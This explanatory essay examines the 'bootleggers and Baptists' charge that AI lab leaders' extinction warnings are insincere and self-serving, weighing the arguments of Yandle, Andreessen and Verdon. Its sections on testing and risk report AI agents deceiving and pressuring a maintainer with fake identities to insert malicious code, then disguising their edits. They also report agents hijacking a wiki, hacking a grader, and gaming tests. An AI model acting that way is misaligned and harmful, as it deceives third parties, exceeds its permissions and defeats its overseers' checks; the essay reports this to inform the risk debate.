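# The "bootleggers and Baptists" charge against AI lab leaders who warn of extinction

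## What is the "bootleggers and Baptists" charge, and who makes it?

Several leaders of the top AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity. Critics who make the "bootleggers and Baptists" charge say that these warnings are false, that nobody who believed them would keep building the technology, and that the regulation the companies ask for would mainly shield them from competitors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the charge in these terms in June 2023, taking the name from a theory of regulation that the economist Bruce Yandle had published forty years earlier.

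The quarrel centers on a one-sentence warning released on May 30, 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on the dangers of AI. Its *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, also signed. Meta's leaders did not, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted.

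The signatories did not ask for a particular law. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, mentioned guardrails and new institutions but gave no specifics. The statement therefore doesn't show who would profit from it, and finding out requires looking at the rules the companies have separately requested. But professors and chief executives had signed the same demand, and Yandle had set out to explain that kind of coalition.

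### Yandle's theory

Yandle's theory grew out of his work in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed federal rules, expecting to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled his surprise that many regulators already knew the economics, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He began to ask what industry and labor want from a regulator, and concluded that they want protection from rivals, new technology, and any loss that could threaten a firm's profits or a worker's job.

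His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts down their legal competitors for a day. The regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer.

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle stated the theory more exactly: social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. The Baptists supply a public reason that a politician can repeat to voters. The bootleggers, who are much less visible, "grease the political machinery" with part of the money they expect to make. Once the law is in force, the Baptists also watch for violations, which helps the bootleggers without their having to pay for it. Earlier economists, especially George Stigler and Sam Peltzman, had explained regulation as a contest among interest groups.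 Yandle called his own idea a footnote to theirs. He added the claim that regulation needs both moral appeals and campaign money.

The wording of the rule matters because the bootlegger and the Baptist can agree only on a ban on legal sales. A Baptist might also be glad to see the state ban *drinking* on Sundays, but a bootlegger would hate that, because he wants less competition and the same demand for alcohol.

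Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, in which Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulfur from the exhaust, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Under a simple limit on emissions, utilities could have saved money by buying low-sulfur coal from the western states, but the scrubber requirement gave them much less reason to buy it. Producers of high-sulfur coal in the East celebrated the law, and so did most environmental groups. The law hurt electricity customers and western miners and, in some cases, Yandle adds, people who simply wanted clean air.

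He tells a similar story about the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules put more than five million acres of public forest off limits to loggers to protect the bird, and lumber prices rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but its profit for the first quarter of 1992 was $86.6 million, 81% more than a year before. The company had hired biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own.

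Yandle's theory explains why some regulations get passed and survive, not whether the Baptists are right about the problem. A biologist could determine whether the owl was in danger without looking at Weyerhaeuser's accounts, and the harm from alcohol or sulfur can also be assessed without knowing who profits from regulating it. Yandle clearly disliked most of the rules he described and often doubted that they achieved what the Baptists had hoped, but those were objections to the rules themselves.

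### Andreessen's version

Andreessen co-founded the early web browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups. He published his essay on June 6, 2023, a week after the extinction statement. In an interview that month, he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

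Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, used nationwide Prohibition as his example instead of the Sunday closing law, and sorted the people calling for AI regulation into Yandle's two groups. His Baptists are true believers in one AI catastrophe or another: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation produced "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open-source AI (models that anyone may download and adapt). He compared this cartel to "too big to fail" banks.

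Andreessen then applied the bootlegger label much more widely, with universities, think tanks, activist groups and the media in mind. Anyone who takes a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger" too. This is looser than Yandle's idea, in which the bootlegger profits from a rule because it removes his competitors. A researcher on a grant has the money whether or not Congress passes anything. Andreessen is describing an ordinary conflict of interest, and Yandle's theory adds nothing to that description.

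The literary scholar Alan Jacobs published a copy of Andreessen's essay with his own hostile notes in the margins. He followed one of Andreessen's links about people "paid to attack AI" and found Stanford researchers who, by his account, had reported many benefits of the technology along with some causes for concern. Jacobs also complained that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he gets richer the more AI succeeds. That is fair up to a point, but Andreessen does close by announcing that his firm will back as many AI builders as it can, so he does not hide his interest. And if a financial interest does not refute the extinction warnings, it does not refute Andreessen's argument either.

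Andreessen argues that even if the Baptists mean well, the bootleggers win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says the Baptists wanted to break up the biggest banks, but the banks co-opted the law and are now "much, much larger". This evidence is thin. The banks may have grown after the act without growing because of it, and while Yandle could point to the clause about scrubbers, Andreessen names no provision that held smaller rivals back.

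Andreessen writes that bootleggers use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", granting that a warning can be true and still serve somebody's business. He also grants that attacking people's motives is not enough, and goes on to argue that AI is not alive and so cannot want to kill anyone.

His remedy has five parts. Governments should let the big AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can" but prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. Startups should be equally free to build, without government help or competition from government-protected companies. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments and companies should work together to use AI against criminals, terrorists and other dangers. Finally, the West should beat China to global dominance in AI.

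The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* identified as a key point of Andreessen's plan his demand that no company win protection through "incorrect claims of AI risk". His argument from regulatory capture to letting AI companies build at full speed depends on those claims being incorrect. If they were correct, the danger of a cartel would be a reason to write the rules with care, and perhaps to keep the companies out of the rule-making, but hardly a reason to let them build at full speed.

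### Which group do the lab leaders belong to?

Andreessen puts AI lab leaders in both groups. By his definition, chief executives who would like a cartel are bootleggers. But when he discusses extinction, he also refers to "the Baptists who are actually building and funding AI", and tells readers to watch what they do and ignore what they say. He uses John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer to suggest that such people play up the danger to make themselves seem more important. He names none of the three lab leaders who had signed the statement on extinction risk the week before.

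Seeking a cartel and exaggerating out of vanity are different accusations, and they are in tension. An executive who wants a cartel could issue the warning without believing any of it, while one who exaggerates out of vanity may well believe most of it and doesn't need a regulator. Andreessen doesn't explain how to tell which motive an executive has.

The lab leaders also don't fit Yandle's original theory well, because they have taken the public role it gives to the Baptists. His bootleggers keep out of sight because a liquor smuggler who testified in favor of the Sunday law would cause it to fail. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed their names and let the center put them at the top of its press release.

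By 1999 Yandle had noticed this complication in the politics around the Kyoto protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, where "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes". His main example was ethanol. Members of Congress from oil-producing regions were attacking a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for ethanol made from corn. To save it, the National Corn Growers Association joined with the renewable fuel lobby and celebrated Earth Day 1998 by advertising ethanol as good for the climate, and the subsidy survived.

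So the theory still applies when a bootlegger makes moral arguments in public. But calling those arguments insincere requires some evidence about the person making them. Yandle had a little, since the corn growers took up global warming just when their subsidy came under threat. Andreessen points instead to the mismatch between what lab leaders say about AI and the fact that they build it. Whether that mismatch shows insincerity is a separate question.

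The source of profit would also differ. A bootlegger gains because the law closes the legal shops while he keeps trading illegally, whereas an AI company in Andreessen's cartel would gain by trading legally, with official approval that newcomers struggle to get. Yandle points out that drug companies whose products are already on the market benefit when consumer groups press the Food and Drug Administration to be cautious about approving new ones. This is probably the best model for the charge against the AI companies. The consumer groups, who are the Baptists in this example, have a point, since some new drugs are dangerous.

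### e/acc and Guillaume Verdon

Andreessen had allies before he wrote the essay. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that in May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a movement named effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom have come to worry about AI. Accelerationists hold that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it down does more harm than good. They call their opponents "doomers", or "decels", for deceleration. Fortune (2023) reported that people who want to slow AI for humanity's safety are a favorite target of the movement.

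Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both pseudonymous, set out the movement's ideas that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The notes start from the thermodynamic claim that life emerged because matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings, and conclude that civilization should keep growing. This argument for speed came almost a year before the extinction statement and does not depend on any view about lobbying.

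In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon had since co-founded Extropic, a startup that designs a new kind of chip for AI and had raised about $14 million, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*. Andreessen had already called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism". That October he had also published a longer manifesto that built on the June essay and listed "tech ethics" among its enemies, as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that Andreessen only formalized a position that e/acc had already made popular.

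Verdon made his own version of the charge that December in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He said his movement wanted to expose maneuvers by the established AI companies. He suggested that certain proposals "might be useful for regulatory capture" and that the doomer mindset was "maybe instrumental to those ends". He was firmer about his fear of a "government backed AI cartel" with absolute power over everyone who lacked access to the technology.

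Verdon wanted liability and markets instead of rules "written by the incumbents". He argued that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does, and that customers, who want reliable products, would then reward the safe ones. Fridman read him four recommendations from a paper by Bengio, Hinton and others. Verdon dismissed the one about spending a third of research budgets on safety as arbitrary. He liked the idea of outside auditors but expected them to appear without a law, because buyers would demand them. Fridman objected that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information. Verdon replied that free speech and free information would solve those problems, but they may not be enough if the first serious accident is a very large one.

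Verdon's argument depends less than Andreessen's on assumptions about anyone's character. He told Fridman that some of the leaders of big tech "are good people", but he thinks this makes no difference because concentrated power will attract worse people who want to take it. He counted the concentration of AI in a few hands among the biggest existential risks, and thought it far more likely than anything in the *Terminator* films. Much of his disagreement with the people who signed the statement is therefore about which catastrophe is worse.

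He is harder on the Baptists. Effective altruism began well, he said, and then became "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power". He complained that OpenAI had almost been lost to this ideology a few weeks earlier, when a couple of its board members had enough power to bring the company down. This fits awkwardly with the warnings about incumbents, since OpenAI was the leading incumbent and the people he accuses of nearly wrecking it can hardly have been acting on its behalf. But Yandle's theory allows for this, because it requires only that the Baptists and bootleggers want the same law, not that they like each other or even meet.

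Andreessen's firm, a16z, still stands by the argument. In January 2026 it re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about his essay that it first released the month he wrote it.

### Three claims in one

Andreessen and Verdon between them make three claims, and it pays to pull them apart:

- **The warnings are false.** Advanced AI is not going to kill everyone, or at least nobody has a good reason to think it might.
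- **The lab leaders who give the warnings while building AI are insincere, or are acting wrongly.** Either they do not believe what they say, or they believe it and go ahead anyway.
- **The rules they ask for serve themselves.** Such rules would raise entry barriers, costs or legal conditions that weigh more on newcomers than on the companies already ahead.

Each claim could be true without the others. Whether a person is sincere about extinction doesn't determine whether they are right about it. Weyerhaeuser made money from the owl rules regardless of how the owls were doing. Andreessen combines two of the claims when he says the extinction argument is so unscientific that he feels entitled to question the motives of those who make it. That inference can be no stronger than his case that the argument is bad.

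Andreessen's remedy requires the warnings to be false and the rules to be self-serving. Verdon's fear of a cartel requires only that the rules be self-serving, so he could hold it even if every lab leader were honest. Proving that Amodei believes what he says would therefore answer only half of the second claim. He might still be wrong to build AI, and the rules he supports might still keep startups out.

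## Are the extinction warnings false, whoever gives them?

If the extinction warnings are false, it hardly matters who gives them. So Andreessen's and Verdon's arguments about AI itself deserve more attention than their remarks about cults and cartels. They argue that AI has no goals, that nobody can test the warnings, that earlier panics about technology came to nothing, that delay costs lives, and that tyranny is a worse danger than runaway machines. Only the claim about goals, if true, would make the warnings false. The points about testing and past panics would leave people without a good reason to believe the warnings. Someone could accept the points about delay and tyranny and still expect AI to kill everyone.

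### "It's not alive"

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". Animals and people have wants because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival, he says, whereas AI is math and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He was still describing AI as code in August 2025, in a podcast conversation that his firm published as Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. Written out, the argument runs:

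1. Only living things, shaped by evolution, have goals.
2. AI is not alive and never will be.
3. So AI has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone.
4. AI could wipe out humanity only if it wanted to.
5. So AI will not wipe out humanity.

Andreessen may well be right that software has no goals, if a goal is a felt desire. But the worry about extinction requires only a weaker sense of the word, in which a system has a goal if it picks actions because they lead to some outcome and tries something else when one fails. A chess program does this, and nobody thinks it is alive. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong outcome could harm people who stood in its way without feeling anything about them.

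Andreessen uses the thinner sense himself when it suits his argument, promising every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". Jacobs, in his margin notes, calls this a bait and switch. If a program can be compassionate enough in this sense to help a child, it can also have goals in this sense and harm people in pursuing them.

Until recently this reply rested mostly on thought experiments. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among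 the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. By AISI's account, it kept looking for a way to finish the task, and some of the ways it found involved other people. Reviewing several incidents, Anthropic likewise described its models as willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

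So goal-directed behavior doesn't require life, and Andreessen's argument fails at its first step. He is also wrong to assume that AI must *want* to kill, since people could use it to kill. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm, and he mentions bioweapons. He says these crimes are already illegal, so the authorities should prevent or prosecute them, but prosecution is no help if the crime kills everyone. He also wants governments to use AI for defense, which is a better answer, but a defense against a weapon that could kill everyone has to work every time.

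The incident was still far from an extinction event. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that block misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. A careful volunteer was enough to stop the agent, which was trying to win a game and showed no sign of seeking power for any other purpose.

It is also unclear whether the agent believed its targets were real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were part of the test, but its reasons were bad. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the excuse that it thought the situation was only a test.

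In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, the technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. He has a point about the word. But he also recounts how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and posed as its administrator, and the real administrator lost his wiki whatever word we use for it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has assessed how much danger such behavior poses. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning its models acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training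 had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their own review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

METR gives no support to the view that the models of summer 2026 were about to kill everybody. It also gives little support to Andreessen's view that AI of any strength is safe, because METR's reason for calm weakens as models get stronger. That doesn't mean strong models will be dangerous, since training may improve too. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones.

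### Can anyone test the warnings?

Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. These are good questions. In 2023 he could fairly complain that they were mostly unanswered, but researchers can now answer parts of them.

Researchers can measure abilities that an AI would need to escape human control. AISI has published tests of whether agents can break out of sealed test environments, copy themselves to other machines, or sabotage AI safety research. Researchers can also measure behavior, and those results are mixed. In September 2026 AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A month later AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, though they also said more often that they were being tested.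 The claim that models trained to finish hard tasks will deceive people along the way can therefore be tested, and at least one unplanned test has supported it.

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, which could let AI improve faster than people can check it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. So even though the company set the threshold in advance, it is still hard to tell whether its models have crossed it.

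The abilities that the threshold concerns are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admits that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that they might recognize tests more often than it thinks. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to seize control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests.

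No test can show for certain in advance how a model much stronger than today's would act once it had a real chance to take control. Researchers can only test weaker models, or strong ones in staged situations that the model may recognize as fake. This is a serious weakness in the extinction warnings and a good reason to distrust anyone who quotes an exact probability.

But Andreessen has the same problem. He says AI will never develop motives that lead it to harm people. That claim covers every future system, and he names no test that could refute it. People also don't usually demand a full trial before they take a danger seriously. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown by testing the parts and modeling how failures combine. AI researchers have no agreed model of how failures would combine, so they can't estimate the risk as well as the engineers can, but they can test some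 of the parts, which is more than Andreessen allows.

### Earlier panics

Andreessen says that every important new technology, from electric lighting to cars to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and he cites the Pessimists Archive, which collects examples. But he grants that many technologies have had bad results, and that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about.

Jacobs asks in the margin whether anyone has ever *correctly* predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. A collection of failed alarms shows that alarms can fail, but to learn how often they do, you have to count the correct ones as well. The physician Alice Hamilton warned in 1925 that lead in gasoline would poison the public, and she was right. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned the gases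 and the worst never happened, so a careless historian might mistake that warning for a false alarm.

Extinction warnings make the counting harder still, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Every such warning on record must therefore have failed or still be unsettled, and this would be true even if the danger had been considerable each time.

Most predictions of ruin have failed, so people have reason to doubt a new one until they see specific evidence. Andreessen's comparison in the 2025 podcast, which likened today's fears about AI to the debates over nuclear technology, helps his case less. If he meant nuclear power, he can argue that exaggerated fear kept coal plants running. But physicists also warned about nuclear weapons, and governments that took those warnings seriously negotiated treaties and inspections.

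### The cost of delay

Andreessen's most emotional argument against slowing down comes from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published in October 2023. In a passage that Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes, he wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it", because medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could do together. He concluded that any deceleration will cost lives and, as 404 Media reported, called letting people die when AI could have saved them "a form of murder". His firm still promotes the manifesto, and in January 2026 it reissued a conversation about it, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

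Andreessen is right that delaying AI would do some harm, and those who favor delay should say how much they expect. A writer at Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. That overlooks the possibility that the general-purpose models people want to slow down may be the ones that would find new drugs.

The comparison can be put as simple arithmetic. Suppose that a year's delay costs *D* lives that AI would have saved, and lowers the probability of extinction by *Δp*. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

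*Δp* × 8 billion > *D*.

About 60 million people die each year. On the assumption most generous to Andreessen, AI would have prevented all of those deaths, and a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to break even. If AI would have prevented a tenth of them, 0.075 points would be enough.

The case for a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and thinks an extra year of safety work would remove a tenth of that, expects the delay to cut the risk by one percentage point and should favor it even on the generous assumption. Someone who starts from 1% and expects the same proportional cut gets a reduction of a tenth of a point, worth 8 million lives, and should oppose the delay if a year of AI progress would save more people than that. Counting future generations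 makes the case for delay much stronger.

A pause in building stronger models would do more harm than good only if AI would soon save very many lives, the pause would delay those benefits, and it would do little for safety. Andreessen's recent statements make the first condition harder to believe. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks that both utopians and doomers expect change to come too fast, given the messy reality of 8 billion people. In Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*, he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. If hospitals and regulators take years to adopt existing AI, pausing the training of new models for a few months would cause fewer deaths than if they adopted it quickly.

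Andreessen never does this sum because he thinks the risk is about zero, so his claim that it is murder to withhold a technology that would have saved people depends entirely on his argument that AI isn't alive. By the same standard, it would seem to be murder to build a technology with a 1% chance of killing everybody, which works out to 80 million expected deaths.

His best way out is to say that delay wouldn't reduce the risk at all, because someone less careful would get there first.

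### Tyranny and China

Verdon fears a government-backed cartel and the people it would attract. That fear applies to any scheme for keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, because such a scheme puts somebody in charge of the technology. He would rather spread AI widely so that no group gets far ahead.

Andreessen also argues that anyone can learn to build AI from free courses, so stopping it might take a world government that monitored every computer, in which case "we would not have a society left to protect". He calls a Chinese victory in AI "the single greatest risk of AI". China's government, he says, sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad through telecom networks, loans and consumer apps.

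These are serious dangers, but they don't make extinction less likely. Andreessen and Verdon are comparing catastrophes, and the comparison depends on how probable each one is and whether governments could slow AI without tyranny. Andreessen overstates how hard that would be, since training the most capable models takes huge data centers, which are much easier to find than laptops.

He has better evidence for his argument about the race with China. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, both Chinese, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the US paused for a year without China's agreement, it could therefore lose its lead, at least in hacking. This is a strong argument against the US pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a pause that China joins.

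Andreessen's slogan for the AI race, "We win, they lose", assumes that the winner will control what it builds, which the people who warn of extinction doubt. He also expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". Although he writes this in a passage about censorship, it fits poorly with his comparison of AI to a toaster.

Verdon's remedy works only if defenders with AI can keep up with attackers who have it. They might in computer security, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Engineered diseases are harder to defend against, because one attacker has to succeed only once, and spreading the technology adds attackers. Verdon's ally Andreessen wants companies, scientists and governments to work "in concert" for Western dominance in AI, which sounds a lot like the concentration of power Verdon fears.

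### What a speaker's interest proves

If every lab leader who signed the extinction statement stood to profit from it, that should change your mind only as far as you were relying on their word. Testimony is evidence to the extent that a speaker is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. If Altman would have signed whether or not the warning was true, his signature isn't evidence for it, and you should return to what you believed before you saw it. You shouldn't think the warning less likely than you did then, because someone profiting from a warning doesn't make it less likely to be true.

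An argument that people can check for themselves is no weaker because the person making it has a financial motive. Somebody who thinks Amodei would say anything for money can still read AISI's account of what Mythos 5 did. Andreessen would say that safety researchers, presumably including those at AISI and METR, are "paid to be doomers". But METR concluded that the current risk was low, which would be surprising if its researchers were paid to spread panic.

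The same rule applies to Andreessen and Verdon, who both have money in AI. Their assurances deserve the same skepticism as Altman's warnings, and their arguments deserve the same hearing. A person's interests also don't reliably predict what they will say. Point Nine invests in AI startups too, yet its *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* is a rejoinder to Andreessen. Its author agreed "100%" with him about the benefits before turning to the rest of his essay.

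Warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are harder to dismiss by pointing to motive. Both signed the statement, and neither runs a company that a licensing rule would protect. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio is a professor who has since chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, and in October 2026 he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, do earn their living from the cause. But they want to stop the labs' work altogether, which would ruin any cartel. A year after the book came out, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) offered a thousand free copies of the book.

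Andreessen could still attribute Hinton's and Bengio's warnings to vanity. Von Neumann joked that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin," and this fits two inventors of modern AI better than it fits most chief executives. But both men already had the Turing Award, and it is hard to see how much more credit they needed.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could still be wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, rejects the extinction warnings, so expertise alone doesn't settle the matter. But LeCun worked for Meta when he first clashed with them over this. Anyone who dismisses testimony from people with a financial stake in AI has to dismiss his as well as Sam Altman's, which leaves Hinton's and Bengio's.

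## If lab leaders believe the warnings, why do they build?

Hinton and Bengio don't run AI companies. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei do, and they also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Many people find that combination absurd, and their reaction can be written as an argument:

1. Anyone who thinks a technology may end humanity should not build it.
2. The lab leaders are building advanced AI.
3. So either they do not think it may end humanity, or they are acting wrongly.

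Accelerationists usually conclude that the leaders don't believe the warning, but nothing in the argument favors that over the possibility that they believe it and build anyway. Plenty of smokers believe that smoking kills, and people do things they consider dangerous or wrong for money, for fame, or because everyone around them is doing the same. The fact that Amodei builds AI is therefore weak evidence about what he believes.

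### Credit for the sin

Andreessen attributes the mismatch between lab leaders' warnings and their actions to vanity. He cites a joke about Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and said after the Second World War that physicists had known sin. John von Neumann joked that Oppenheimer was claiming credit for the sin. On this view, warning that your invention could destroy the world is a way to call it important without seeming to boast, so Andreessen advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words."

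Some lab leaders may well be vain in this way. But Oppenheimer is an awkward example, because he was right about what he had helped to build, even though he may have enjoyed his guilt. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed well over 100,000 people.

The dates also count against the idea that the companies made up the danger to win favorable laws. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Both men took up their cause before they had companies to protect, unlike the corn growers in Yandle's ethanol story, though that doesn't prove the two are as worried now.

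### "Agree not to build it"

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

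David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House "AI and crypto czar" until March, replied almost immediately. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down but to stop asking for legal favors in return. He pointed out that they are the frontier, and said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was "for you to agree not to build it". He also told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

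Sacks is right that no law forces Anthropic to train a stronger model. His reply works well against any executive who talks as if he had no choice about joining the race.

It works less well against Amodei's request that everybody slow down. If Anthropic stopped by itself and OpenAI's next model then killed everyone, Anthropic's staff would die too. A government can sincerely want a disarmament treaty and still keep its missiles until the other side signs. So a leader who truly feared extinction might press for a general slowdown and still see little point in slowing down alone. Whether he would be right depends on what his rivals would do if he slowed down.

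### "Rivals would build anyway"

Amodei's defense is that many companies can build powerful AI, so the danger depends heavily on how they do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), he says he helped found Anthropic because he believed a careful company could make the total risk lower than if it didn't exist. It would publish its safety methods for others to copy, and its good practices would put pressure on competitors. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. After a few recruits had done so, he says, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

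Some invented figures show how the defense works. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is:

- 10% if the careful lab stays and does not speed up the race;
- 12% if the careful lab leaves, because the companies that remain take less care;
- 13% if the careful lab stays and its presence speeds up the race, leaving everyone less time for safety work.

Lab leaders who believe their technology has a 10% chance of killing everybody should still stay if their lab doesn't speed up the race, because leaving would raise that chance to 12%. They should leave if the lab does speed up the race.

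In practice nobody knows for sure. Let *q* be the probability that the lab's presence speeds up the race. The average risk from staying is then 10 + 3*q* percent, and staying is better when

10 + 3*q* < 12, or *q* < 2/3.

A leader who puts *q* at 1/2 faces an 11.5% risk if he stays, and he should stay. But if he has overrated his own lab and the risk without it would be only 11%, staying is better only when *q* is below 1/3, so he should leave.

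The choice depends on whether the lab's care removes more risk than its presence adds. The overall level of danger doesn't affect it, so adding twenty points to every figure would leave the answer the same. The first step of the dilemma is therefore false as it stands, because someone who thinks a technology may end humanity can have a good reason to build it if others will build it less carefully.

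Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, makes a similar calculation for Anthropic. By his account, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at around 15 to 25%. Dearnaley says that if things have about an 80% chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and only 60% in anyone else's, stopping alone is a bad bet. That follows, but it depends entirely on the twenty-point gap, which he offers only as a supposition.

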